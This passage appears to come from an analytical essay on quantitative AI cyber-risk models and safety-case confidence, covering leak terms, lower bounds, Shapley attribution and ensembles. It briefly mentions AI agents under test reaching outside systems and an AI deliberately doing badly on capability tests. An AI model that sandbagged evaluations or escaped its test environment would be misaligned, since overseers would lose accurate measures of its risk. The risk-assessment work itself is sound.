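Researchers have begun to build AI risk models detailed enough for these tests. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, with the steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts estimate how each number changes when attackers have an AI that can solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

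The nine models leave out most possible scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper, counts 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. Murray and colleagues favoured combinations common in the past, then removed unrealistic ones, near-duplicates and those where they expected AI to make little difference. The companion paper concedes a bias towards familiar attacks, but argues that new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI worm, probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

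That may be true, but a small missing pathway can still change a ranking if it passes through a single defence. The forecast is also hard to check. AI agents under test reached outside systems during 2026, so one of the new kinds of attacker appeared within the year, but this doesn't show how much of the total risk comes from such agents.

Pathways can also be missing inside each model. Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker has to complete every step, which puts all the steps under one AND gate. Suppose an attack has three steps with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The attack succeeds with probability 0.04, and halving the probability of any one step halves that figure. FV is 1 for every step, so it can't rank the defences.

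Now suppose attackers know an unlisted way to complete the second step. Risk modellers can represent this with a "leak" term $\lambda$, a residual pathway inside one step:

$$P(\text{step succeeds}) = 1 - (1-\lambda)(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the step succeeds with probability 0.28 and the attack with probability 0.056. Halving $p$ now cuts the attack's probability by only 32%, while halving the chance of success at either of the other steps still cuts it by half. A leak in one step therefore makes the listed defence at that step less valuable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that leak terms are important but sets them to zero for simplicity. Giving them nonzero values one step at a time would be an easy structural test of the published models.

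The researchers tested their probabilities more thoroughly than the structure of their model. In one experiment, they falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, though it comes from only one reviewer. They don't report a similar test in which they deleted a step or an alternative route. The experiments with pruned fault trees give some reason to expect that the expert would have been worse at noticing such deletions.

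They also compared nine human experts with five simulated ones, which were copies of a language model given different professional backgrounds. Both groups estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and their probabilities for it differed by 6% on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers differed far more, and the increase in total risk from AI could be over ten times larger when calculated from the human experts' estimates. Both groups worked with the same steps, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the steps were complete.

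### Whether partial models still rank well

Jackson and colleagues discuss these models in a workshop report. They would use the lower bounds from partial models to compare interventions, but not to set a safety threshold, which needs something closer to an upper bound.

A partial model gives a lower bound on the total risk only if it does not exaggerate the listed risks or leave out safeguards, since a missing safeguard raises the computed risk. The tenfold difference between the human and simulated experts shows how easily the listed risks could be exaggerated.

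Even if both conditions hold, lower bounds may rank interventions in the wrong order, because a lower bound on each benefit does not bound the difference between benefits. The invented company's original estimates of the benefit of improving each safeguard were all valid lower bounds, but the option that ranked last was the best one once the fine-tuning route was included.

If attackers can switch routes, the modelled benefit may not be a lower bound either. A better classifier has no benefit if all attackers use the programming interface.

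The claim holds up better in some cases than the fine-tuning example suggests. Suppose the omitted risk is as large as the modelled risk, 0.003 a year, and passes through one of the eight combinations of safeguards in the sweep. FV still ranks the right safeguard first in five of the eight cases, and RAW does so in all eight. Each measure gets the complete order right in four. If the omitted risk grows to 0.01 a year, RAW also ranks the right safeguard first in only five. These counts aren't probabilities, because the eight combinations are unlikely to be equally common. They suggest that a partial model is more useful for choosing one safeguard to improve than for ordering the whole list.

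The cyber models provide some evidence from real estimates. Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to calculate how much each factor contributed to the increase in risk from AI. This method averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Because the models multiply their factors, the Shapley value reduces to the logarithm of each factor's own increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, the method would attribute a third of the increase in risk to the first change and two-thirds to the second.

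No factor was the main driver across the nine models. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be insignificant in another, or even reduce the risk. Gaining initial access was among the most important steps in many scenarios, but its contribution was negative in some. Someone who had modelled only a few of the nine could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others, and a tenth scenario might differ again. Some of this variation may be an artefact, because the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow in several models. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

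Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether the order of Shapley values stays the same when different people supply the inputs. They say that a stable order shows only that the model is coherent, and the invented company illustrates this limit. Its three safeguards together prevent 1.197 successful attacks a year in the original model, of which the Shapley method credits 0.55 to refusal training, 0.54 to the classifier and 0.10 to vetting. Vetting stays last if the analyst halves or doubles any or all of the failure probabilities and attempt rates. It stays last, at 0.29, even after the analyst adds the fine-tuning route, although improving vetting would then prevent more attacks than improving either of the others. The order is stable because it reflects how much protection each safeguard provides in total, which doesn't show which safeguard to improve next.

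They count agreement between models as a good sign. That agreement would come from an ensemble, a collection of models with different structures or inputs. Weather forecasters combine models this way, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and can check their forecasts against the weather every day. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic attacks with AI, so the weights would depend mostly on judgement.

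Models in an ensemble may also rely on the same evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of tests that underestimate an AI's abilities, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the AI deliberately did badly. This would lower the estimates in every model that used those tests, and the models would still agree. A company would learn more from an ensemble whose models were built to include different pathways. It could make three copies of its model, add a residual pathway through refusal training to the first, through the classifier to the second and through vetting to the third, then see which decisions all three support.

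### Confidence in claims that nobody made

A safety case without numerical routes needs a different test, since it has no cut sets to extend. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries two ways of combining confidence in the parts of an argument. The "product" method multiplies the confidence levels, and the "sum of doubts" method adds up the remaining doubts. On a fragment with seven parts, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall:

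$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95 \qquad\qquad 1 - 7 \times 0.007 \approx 0.95$$

Neither calculation accounts for an eighth claim that the argument needed but left out. Leaving a claim out has the same effect as giving it 100% confidence. If the missing claim were that no other pathway matters, and reviewers had 80% confidence in it, the overall figure would drop to 76% by the product method and 75% by the sum of doubts.

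The developer can allow for missing pathways by adding a separate claim that the list of pathways is complete. The paper's cyberattack example partly does this. It splits the top claim into two parts, that the AI would not give attackers meaningful help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. The second part covers attacks nobody has listed, so reviewers can at least assign some doubt to it. They may well assign too little, as people did with "all other problems" in the car experiments.

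The paper relies mainly on people to find gaps in the argument. It recommends that outside "safety-case red-teamers" look for defeaters, and that developers prioritise these by their likely effect on the argument, their probability and the work needed to address them. Like an importance measure, this priority list can include only doubts that somebody has raised. A doubt about completeness lowers confidence in the top claim but does not favour any safeguard, so it leaves the ranking unchanged.
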